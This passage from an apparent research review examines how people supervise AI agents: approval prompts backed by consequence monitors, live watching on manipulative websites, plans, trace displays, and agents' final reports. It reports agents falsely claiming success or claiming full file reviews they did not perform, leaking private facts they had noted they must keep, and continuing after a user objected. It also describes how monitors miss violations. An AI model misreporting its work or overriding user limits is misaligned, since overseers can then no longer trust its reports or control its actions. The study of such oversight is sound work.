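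### When the consequence statement is wrong or incomplete

The participants saw correct statements of the consequences. In a real product, software would have to work these out, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do so. It records the tool calls the agent actually makes. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links that file to everything the agent used to create it, and it keeps those links when the agent copies the file.

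These links can mislead a reviewer even when they are accurate. A file of totals calculated from raw invoice rows has the same origin as a file containing the rows themselves, so a reviewer who reads only that the attachment came from raw rows might refuse a good report. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent did with the rows.

The monitor can miss violations too. In a separate test without participants, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It identified 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when its records were incomplete. In the user study, people refused 58 of 80 cumulative violations when they had a correct statement. If they refused the same share of the violations this monitor identified, they would refuse about 63% of all cumulative violations, or 46% with incomplete records, though they might also refuse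 a few that the monitor did not identify.

A false statement from the monitor could be worse than none. If the monitor misses the copying step and describes the attachment as summary totals, the description matches the restriction, so the user has little reason to check the log, where they might otherwise have noticed that the agent had selected raw rows.

Research on AI advice suggests that people would catch some false statements but miss many. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the evidence one click away. Of the people who received no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who received one. On average, participants used wrong verdicts 36% of the time. Written explanations made no reliable difference to this rate, so reading less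 evidence did not measurably harm decisions in this study.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without (40.0%). The explanations did not detectably help people tell right advice from wrong. Likewise, a consequence statement may help people when it is correct but may not make its own errors easier to spot.

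Experience may not correct misplaced trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on their answers were persuaded as much by an adviser that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. Users who approve a harmful data transfer may get no feedback either. For example, an auditor who receives too much data may not complain.

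Omissions could be a more common problem than false claims. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented content. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. Someone approving a file transfer has a similar difficulty, because a true statement about the transfer can leave out the fact they need to make the decision.

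Safety features can also lead people to trust an agent more. Li and colleagues found that people who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign of a careful system. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display of an agent's steps raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues propose linking every claim to the log entries behind it and marking where evidence is missing. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), a design proposal, adds that approval screens should separate facts verified by the system from summaries written by the model. This matters because an attacker who controls the agent may also control its summary. But links help only the people who open them. One participant in Li and colleagues' study checked the first few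 things and trusted the rest once those matched. Hossain and colleagues call for a study measuring how often reviewers catch deliberately planted wrong and incomplete statements.

A monitor that can work out the consequences of actions can also block them without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this in simulated attacks on two small language models. Blocking reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

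They therefore suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and asking people about the uncertain cases. This would spare people many prompts, but the remaining decisions would be those with missing evidence. We can't tell from the user study how well people would handle those decisions, because participants who saw the log or the consequence statement had all the relevant facts.

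## Watching an agent while it works

Someone watching an agent live has to notice when to step in, whereas an approval prompt tells them when to decide. Suppose an agent is buying bin bags. One side of the screen shows the shop's website as the agent scrolls, clicks and types, and the other shows text in which the agent states its plan or describes its actions. If the agent puts two packs in the basket, the user has to see the number change, remember asking for one, and press pause before the agent pays.

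OpenAI's browser agent Operator has a "Watch Mode", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way for users to follow the agent in real time and catch mistakes directly. In principle, people can stop an agent between any two steps. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents with agents, includes cases in which the failure was visible but the chance to stop it passed before anyone could act. In other cases, the agent received the user's objection and continued anyway.

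A count of how often people step in during live supervision mixes caught errors with technical help and newly stated preferences. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people corrected mistakes and added preferences, but they also took over when the agent couldn't handle a dropdown menu or a captcha, and sometimes stopped it in advance on tasks it had got wrong before.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

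A dark pattern is a page design that steers visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, researchers built 16 mock shopping, video and social media sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised the AI agent Operator on the other eight.

The supervisors watched a recording of Operator with its text beside it and could pause at any point. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the rest of the task counted as disagreement.

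On average across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. The paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in four of those, everyone avoided it under both conditions. Supervising participants did better in ten tasks and worse in two. The rates for single tasks are very uncertain because only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice moves the rate by about nine percentage points.

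It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. The experiment compared people working alone with people supervising Operator, and Operator was good at avoiding these manipulations. In an earlier phase the researchers had run it on the same sites with nobody watching. It avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the tasks this way gives the following averages, calculated from the published rates:

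| Manipulation avoided | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks where Operator had avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, a supervisor could score well on the first 11 tasks by doing nothing. The other five tasks are better evidence of how well people supervise, and supervisors failed them nearly half the time. They did best with pre-selected settings (80% avoidance, compared with 33% for people working alone) and confusingly worded questions (82% compared with 45%). But only a third of supervisors found information that a site had disguised as irrelevant, and only a quarter avoided registering on a site that wrongly implied they had to.

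### Stopping often and recognising the problem

Supervisors can avoid a manipulation without recognising it. Participants ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The researchers counted this as avoiding the manipulation, whether or not the participant had recognised it.

If an agent visits 100 websites and falls for a trick on 50 of them, a supervisor who stops 60 of the 100 runs at random will, on average, prevent 30 of the 50 bad outcomes, a detection rate of 60%. The supervisor will also stop 30 of the 50 harmless runs, so the false alarm rate is 60% too and d′ is zero.

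We can't check whether the real participants were like this, because every website in the experiment contained a manipulation. Without harmless runs, we can't measure the false alarm rate needed to calculate d′. Participants working alone could also skip tasks, but it is probably easier to abandon a recording than a purchase you have nearly finished yourself.

Participants' reports don't suggest that supervising an agent helped them notice manipulation. After each task, they were asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. With 22 participants, a difference this size could easily be chance.

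### Attentional tunnelling

In interviews, four participants said that they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One of them accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later went back to the site and realised that the bags might be too small. Another had not seen the other products.

The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that people focus on the path the agent has taken and lose sight of the rest of the page. It probably happens because a shopper has to compare several products to pick one, whereas a supervisor only has to decide whether the agent's click looks reasonable. If so, supervisors should be worst at catching choices that look fine alone but poor beside the alternatives, for example when there is a better deal two rows further down the page.

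The split screen added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the text and the browser, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had done something. One assumed it had picked a product because it was the cheapest, but wasn't sure. This guessing also took attention away from the page.

Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. This suggests that part of the problem with live watching is that nothing alerts people to most of the important moments. Examining an action doesn't guarantee judging it correctly, though, as the results on approval prompts show.

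### Agreeing on a plan before the agent starts

If supervisors lose track of the overall task once the agent starts acting, it might help to show them a plan first. Many agents can write one for the user to edit before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5. Each participant worked through six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

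Three of the six plans had flaws. In the clearest case, the user requested two currency transactions and the plan put both into one step. Participants had learned in a tutorial that the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the plan as written would not produce the second transaction. When participants could not edit the plan, no run succeeded, yet 80% to 89% of them said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. When they could edit it, only 10% to 13% of runs ended correctly.

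Across all three flawed plans, He and colleagues report that only 3% to 27% of participants in each group had "calibrated" trust, meaning they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. These figures somewhat understate how well people judged the plans, because the researchers counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan fell short of the top rating. The assistant completed 78% of runs from the imperfect credit card plan without help, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the result. The currency task is better evidence because its plan could not work as written.

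Editing also made correct plans worse. In a task about setting alarms, the original plan led to a correct result in 89% to 95% of runs, compared with 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

Checking each action helped in one of six tasks. In that task, a user asked for a trip to Japan and gave 11 details covering sights, dates and a hotel budget. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the original plan, 6% of runs ended correctly when the assistant ran by itself and 23% did when participants reviewed each action. Most reviewed runs still went wrong, even though participants could override every action. Reviewers were no better at judging the outcome afterwards. Their trust matched the actual result in 38% of cases, compared with 37% for people who had reviewed nothing.

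Of the 124 people who could review actions, 114 changed at least one, and together they replaced the assistant's action with their own 445 times. Yet with the original plans, average accuracy over the six tasks was 53% with review and 54% without. Some interventions must have been unnecessary or harmful, or so many of them would have improved accuracy. Reviewing actions also took more effort and left people less confident.

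Some of the failures happened because participants could not change the plan once the assistant had started, not because they failed to notice a problem. Anyone who saw halfway through that a currency transaction was missing had no way to add it. The success rates are also out of date, because GPT-3.5 is very old and current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind. However, people may be just as ready to trust a neat, numbered plan from a newer agent.

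### Preventing problems and catching them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, report a better result for plans. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites and compared four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in delegation structure (roughly, how the user and the agent divide decisions) and engagement level (how closely the user stays involved).

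Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once a problematic action was visible, plans did not improve people's success at correcting it as much. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

This is compatible with what He and colleagues found. A plan can prevent an unwanted action by keeping the agent away from a risky page, without the user ever noticing that the page was risky. For example, if a user and an agent agree to buy from one particular shop, the agent never visits another shop where a pre-ticked box would have signed the user up for a subscription. He and colleagues tested whether people could find a mistake in the plan itself, which is harder.

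The figures for correction need careful interpretation because researchers can measure correction only in runs where a problem occurs. If one strategy prevents more problems than another, the problems that remain under each may differ in kind. In the invented example below, each column describes 100 runs, and users always stop 75% of obvious problems and 25% of subtle ones.

| | Without a plan | With a plan |
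|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems | 40, of which users stop 30 | 8, of which users stop 6 |
| Subtle problems | 40, of which users stop 10 | 40, of which users stop 10 |
| Share of problems stopped | 50% | 33% |
| Problems that get through | 40 | 32 |

Here the plan prevents most of the obvious problems but none of the subtle ones. Users still spot each kind at the same rate, but the share of problems they stop falls from 50% to 33% because a larger proportion of the remaining problems are subtle. That share alone would suggest that plans make people worse supervisors, even though fewer unwanted actions get through.

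The distortion could also be in the opposite direction if plans mainly prevented subtle problems. The users could differ too, because those who read a plan carefully may remove the risky step, and those who later face a problem would then tend to be less careful.

Chen and colleagues' results therefore don't settle whether plans help people catch the unwanted actions that still occur. One fairer measure is the share of all runs in which an unwanted action happens and nobody corrects it, because it counts every run under every strategy. To measure noticing on its own, researchers could also plant the same fault at the same point in every run, whatever the participant had agreed to beforehand.

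Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings point to the same difficulty as the split-screen study. Whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether they could recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement.

### Noticing when an agent reveals private information

Privacy leaks are hard to notice during live supervision because many look like ordinary browsing. *SPILLage* (2026) argues that an agent can overshare through any action a website can observe, even without typing or sending the private fact.

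*AgentTell* (2026) measures how often agents reveal private information through their actions. In its tests, an agent learns something private on one website and then does a task on another, which it could finish without revealing what it learned. In one example, a user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union's member list and forbids it to disclose the role to any other site. Agents revealed the private information in 61.1% of sessions. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it must not share the information, but it still revealed the information in 56.7% of those sessions.

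These tests involved no human supervisors, but a supervisor could easily miss this kind of disclosure. For example, the agent might read about the union role and later select a discount for union officials on an insurance site. The screen would show only a click on a discount. To object, the supervisor would have to remember where the agent learned about the role, recall the instruction, and realise that the insurer can record the click. A supervisor who relied on the text panel might read the agent's promise to keep the fact private and feel reassured.

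The best evidence on whether people notice leaks comes from agents' messages rather than live browsing. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, nearly half of the participants accepted an agent's message that revealed sensitive information. Some may have missed the leak, and others may have noticed it and not minded.

To separate the two, the researchers compared the reasons people gave for their choice with the harm ratings they gave later, once they had been shown each sensitive detail. Using these answers and others, a clustering algorithm sorted all but four of the 300 participants into six groups:

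| Choice and main reason | People | Rated something in the agent's message harmful when shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred own message, citing privacy | 85 | Yes |
| Preferred own message, mostly for its personal voice | 38 | Yes |
| Preferred own message, mostly for its personal voice | 22 | No |
| Accepted the agent's message, often for its detail | 64 | Yes |
| Accepted the agent's message as more useful | 58 | No |
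| Mixed choices, after including the same harmful details in their own message | 29 | Yes |

The 64 people in the fourth row most clearly failed to notice a problem. They accepted the message, then judged part of it harmful as soon as someone pointed it out. The 58 people in the row below may have read the same kind of detail and found it acceptable. A larger warning might help the first group but would do little for the second.

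Refusing the agent's message also didn't prove that a person had noticed the leak. Of the 145 people in the first three groups, 60 kept their own message for reasons that had little to do with privacy. They would count as successful overseers in a study that recorded only their choices. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such people will accept leaks too once agents can write in a more personal voice.

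Of the 216 people who later rated something harmful, 85 (39%) had raised privacy when refusing the message. This is the closest figure here to a detection rate. It may be too low, since people can notice a leak but give another reason for their choice, and being told about a disclosure can make it seem worse. But users may notice less in practice, because everyone here had just written their own version of the message and could compare the agent's version with it. Users don't normally have such a version, and someone watching a live agent also has less time to read.

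An informed user's judgment doesn't always settle whether a disclosure was acceptable, because the information may be about someone else, who might well disagree. Some of the messages exposed other people, such as a therapist's patient or a rival candidate for a job. Participants tended to rate disclosing other people's information as less harmful than disclosing their own.

People who had overlooked a privacy problem lost little trust in the agent even after seeing what they had missed. Median trust among these 64 people fell from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale by the end of the exercise. Among the 85 who had spotted a problem themselves, it fell from 5 to 2.

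## Reading step lists and screenshots after a run

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and check the work when they came back. Someone who checks afterwards doesn't have to keep up with the agent, but they have to read the whole trace, and the agent may already have paid for the wrong ticket. Hossain and colleagues gave people a log to help them judge one pending action, whereas someone reviewing a finished run doesn't know which action to look at.

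### Finding one bad step

Magentic-UI, the system used in all three studies, produces a typical trace that starts with the plan and then describes every action in text. The user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary, or click an icon beside an action to open a screenshot. The trace ends with the final answer, which is the agent's own account of the result and may be inaccurate.

The answer usually depends on only a few of these steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 trajectories of web agents in *HANSEL* and labelled each step that a person would need to verify the answer, such as setting a filter or reading a price. The average trajectory had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. The labelling took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per trajectory.

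Even people who read every step don't always agree on where an agent went wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each trajectory. They agreed well but not perfectly on whether there was a mistake (Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and on which step it was in (0.73).

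In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked the step that caused each failed run and the step where the failure first became visible. These can be far apart. An agent might read the wrong row of a price list in step 4 and show nothing odd until the total in step 15, so a reader who doubts the total has to work backwards to find the error.

Software can point out some faults. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a visual trace for coding agents that marks errors in red. In one example, a user opened the red steps and worked out that the agent had finished its research but could not save the results. The marking works because a failed command produces an error message, which a guessed ticket price does not.

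### What people missed in an ordinary trace

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once. They worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users. Even so, many completed attempts ended with a wrong result: 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

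These are failure rates for the person and the agent together, not detection rates. Three of the six participants whose agent estimated the aquarium's youth price noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Two people asked for the lower price for Washington residents, and the agent failed to provide it. The closest figure to a detection rate is three out of six, and with so few people, the plausible range is about 12% to 88%.

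In the failed pizza order described earlier, the text listed three added items but the cart held only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the missing item, but reading the text more carefully would not.

*AgentStepper* (2026) provides some evidence that showing people what an agent actually changed helps them find bugs. Computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for bugs in two agent programs. In one, a tool reported success although the agent's edit never reached the code. People with ordinary logs found the bug in two of 12 attempts, while people whose viewer showed the code changes after each step found it in six of ten. If the two displays were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is promising but uncertain. The viewer also summarised each step in one sentence, which may explain part of the improvement.

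### Flowcharts, cited text and specifications

The second study tested three shorter displays with 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information to confirm it.

- The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
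- The cited text justified the answer in a short passage, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

All three displays came with highlighted screenshots and access to the full trace. The researchers based the displays on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, the specification showed that requirement as met.

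| | Flowchart | Cited text | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Mean time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Mean time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

The specification looks best, but each format had its own three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, so the difference may come from the tasks. For example, one wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offered classes before 7am, which some people would doubt in any format.

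The scoring also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as a detection for both wrong answers in the cited-text format but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. Chance also makes the gap between the flowchart and the specification uncertain. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from 2 points in the flowchart's favour to 54 points in the specification's.

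The specification also took more than two minutes longer per task than either alternative. Participants had estimated needing about seven minutes to do these tasks by hand, but checking the agent's answer took almost nine. Delegating a task saves the user little time if checking the answer takes about as long as doing the task. The measured times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so ordinary checking would be faster.

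### A specification linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Selecting a requirement highlighted the text and screenshots that supported it. The display also distinguished between requirements that the evidence contradicted and those the agent could not confirm.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied which tasks went with which display and reminded participants when they had spent five minutes on a task.

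| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, when people correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, with a correction for small samples. People who found an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. Their times typically varied by about 62 seconds around the average, so the improvement was about two thirds of that spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

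The new display hardly changed accuracy in this sample, but the interval is wide, from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 22 points better. The published figures also imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, since people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

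The interval for time includes zero, so the display may not make error-finding faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is one of nine that the researchers calculated. If the display had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. The confidence result is also based on only 11 missed errors per display, some of which probably came from the same people.

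With the ordinary trace, people gave an average confidence of 3.6 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.1 when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7. If the effect on confidence is real, users of the new display can't rely on feeling unsure to decide which answers need a second look.

With twelve participants, this study was too small to settle questions like these. It had 24 judgements of wrong answers per display, but researchers would need about 375 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 64%, even if every judgement were independent.

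Two other experiments tested displays that point people to the evidence. In the HANSEL study, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people live copies of the web pages behind an answer, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) had 92 students check answers and step-by-step screenshots with and without highlighted evidence.

| | Participants | Success on wrong answers, simpler display | Success on wrong answers, new display |
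|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | 54% | 54% |
| HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 61% | 68% |
| PageGuide, Nguyen and colleagues | 92 | 60% | 70% |

HANSEL's participants had to give the correct answer themselves, which is harder than spotting that the agent's answer is wrong. They worked faster with the new display, and their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

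The PageGuide result is stronger because students with highlights also accepted more of the correct answers, 86% instead of 71%. The highlights therefore did not just make them more suspicious. By the formula given earlier, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.6, though students with highlights still missed three in ten wrong answers. The simpler display had no highlights or references, and 15% of participants said that without them they could not confirm what the agent had done. One assumed that the third item in a shopping cart was the orange without being able to see it. Because the simpler display gave so little evidence, the comparison doesn't measure how much highlights add to a full trace.

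### Taking a reasonable process as proof of a correct result

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, so the result was believable.

It makes sense to look at the agent's process, because a strange process often reveals an error. One participant caught a mistake by noticing that the agent never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, as the task required. But a sensible process is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. To find a cheap flight, an agent should open a travel site, enter the dates and sort by price. A list of those steps looks the same if the agent enters the wrong dates.

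This could explain why people did worst with the flowchart, which showed the order of the steps but little about how the agent carried them out. The tasks were unbalanced, so it is impossible to be sure.

A flawed process can still produce a correct answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of successful runs. An agent may misread one source and then correct the mistake using another. People therefore have to check the result as well as the steps.

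Experiments on other AI systems suggest that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people too ready to agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew a relevant fact, and the researchers had told them that the AI lacked it. Showing the AI's detailed reasoning still raised agreement with its answer from 77.3% to 81.7%. People using agents are often in the same position, because they know things about their family or budget that they never thought to mention.

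In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), 41.9% of the answers people accepted were wrong when they saw a reasoning trace, and 43.6% were wrong when they saw a summary of the trace. These percentages depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so they don't predict what would happen with an agent. The more useful finding is that the share was lowest when the explanation gave reasons both for and against the answer, because a trace usually gives only reasons for what the agent did.

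People also tend to check whatever is easiest. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, nine of the 12 participants checked things like arithmetic, and participants often missed an error elsewhere in the task. The arithmetic can be correct even if the ticket price is wrong. Participants cited a reasonable process less often than in the second study, but one accepted the answer because the listed requirements and assumptions seemed sensible. A row of green ticks may give people the same unjustified confidence as a logical series of steps.

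### Losing the context

Removing the process from the display causes a different problem, because readers can lose track of the order of events. The specification followed that order least closely, and some participants couldn't work out how its separate points fitted together. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. The cited text could also present steps out of order, which made it hard to find an early mistake that undermined everything after it.

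On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last when asked which display they preferred, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first. These rankings are opinions, and the second study did not measure how accurately people judged answers with the full trace alone.

Some confusion might help people catch errors. The researchers suggest that a display that doesn't show the full process could make people think harder, which would fit the finding that people detected more errors and took longer with the specification. Alternatively, people may have caught more errors because they spent longer looking. A study that gave everyone the same tasks and the same amount of time could separate these explanations.

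### What the agent did not do

A list of actions doesn't show steps the agent skipped. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. It returned real tuna recipes, and the results looked fine. To notice the omission, a user would have had to visit the site or wonder what was further down the page.

In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. HANSEL has a similar limit because it can show people only the pages the agent visited.

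In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder missing information is to spot. They showed each of 800 people one example of an AI system's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error.

| Type of reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
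| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Comparing each detection rate with the 15.5% false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions and about 1.5 for contradictions. Readers can see a contradiction on the page but have to supply a missing fact themselves. Some participants may also have thought the omitted step was too obvious to mention. Moral reasoning is quite different from booking tickets, but omissions are probably also hard to notice in agent traces, where people aren't usually told to look for errors.

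Many of an agent's assumptions are omissions of this kind. The Seattle Aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim the resident price, and the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the family were residents. In both cases, it did whatever took the least work. A step list would not mention a box that the agent left unticked.

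If the specification includes the line "assumes you do not live in Washington", the user can see this omission and reject it. Six participants in the second study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. But the lists can also have gaps, and two participants in the third study worried that a short list meant something was missing.

The researchers wrote these lists by hand, but in a real product software would have to write them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested how well eight AI models could do similar work on software projects. In one test, the models received a project description with requirements deleted and had to identify what the code did that the description no longer covered. The best score was 0.56 out of 1. In another, the models read real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected and tried to identify the decision that prompted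 the objection. The best score was 0.52. Newer models may do better, but an incomplete list could lead users to think the agent had made no other assumptions.

When Park and colleagues asked models specifically about missing steps, detection of omissions rose to 90%, but the models also reported errors in half of the correct examples. A list produced this way might make the one assumption that matters hard to find among many that don't.

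### When the user's criteria change

A specification is easiest to check if the user knows from the start what a correct result looks like, but participants in the first study often didn't. Seven of the 12 changed their goals after seeing some or all of the result. Five of them added dishes once they saw the menu, and another asked for a table comparing several sellers when a restaurant's website had technical problems. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

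If a user writes the requirements before the run and then changes their mind, the agent may tick every item on a list that no longer matches what they want. Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the changes. Others wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and continue from there. Without such controls, a user who spots an unwanted assumption may have to run the whole task again, which gives them a reason to accept the assumption.

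The agent could ask about each choice as it arises, and six participants in the first study welcomed its questions or wanted more of them. But asking about every source and default would bring back the constant interruptions that people were trying to avoid by leaving the agent alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest asking only about important choices and listing the rest for later review, although which choices are important depends on the user. Every task in the third study had a single expected answer, yet three of the 12 participants said they would have changed some of the agent's assumptions if the task had been their own.

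## Agent summaries and success reports that reassure wrongly

Most agents end a run by reporting what they did and whether it worked. This report is far shorter than the trace, so someone in a hurry may read nothing else. In an example from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the airline's database has no record of this. The customer would have little reason to check. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system it was working on shows otherwise.

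Someone who reads only a false final report will not open the step list, where they might find the failure, unless they become suspicious first.

### How often final reports are wrong

Advani measured false success in two sets of test tasks. In tau2-bench, agents from eight model families handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and software compared the final database with the correct result. In AppWorld, agents used email, payment, music and shopping apps, and some of them recorded whether they had succeeded or failed. The AppWorld agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

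In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied one agent on 361 desktop tasks in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent scored an average of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for people.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. The researchers checked each agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. An AI judge then decided whether the agent had disclosed which files it hadn't read.

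These three studies used test tasks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared their claims with the records of the work.

| Setting | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (tau2-bench) | 1,730 failed runs | 616 (36%) ended in a false claim of success |
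| Personal apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a status | 1,425 (76%) had the status "success" |
| Desktop tasks | 71 failed runs | 64 (90%) ended in a claim of success |
| File reviews | 774 reviews with at least one unread file | 409 (53%) included a false claim of a full review, and 213 (28%) left the gap unmentioned |
| Real coding sessions | 435 work reports | 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim |

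Averaging these percentages would be a mistake because each has a different denominator. The first three rows cover only runs that failed, so they don't show how often a user would receive a false report. In tau2-bench, 8,146 of the 9,876 runs succeeded, and only 6% of all runs ended in false success.

Users could learn almost nothing from the desktop agent's claims of success, because it made them about equally often whether or not the task had worked. The agent completed 290 of its 361 tasks, and it claimed success in 267 of those 290 runs and in 64 of the 71 failures. Before reading a report, a user who knew the agent's overall record would have put the chance of success at 80.3%. After reading a claim of success, they should put it at 80.7%, the share of such claims that were true.

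This wasn't true of a much weaker agent that Kumar and colleagues also examined, which completed 32% of the same tasks. Its success claims were true 45% of the time, which is higher than its completion rate, so they carried some information even though most were false.

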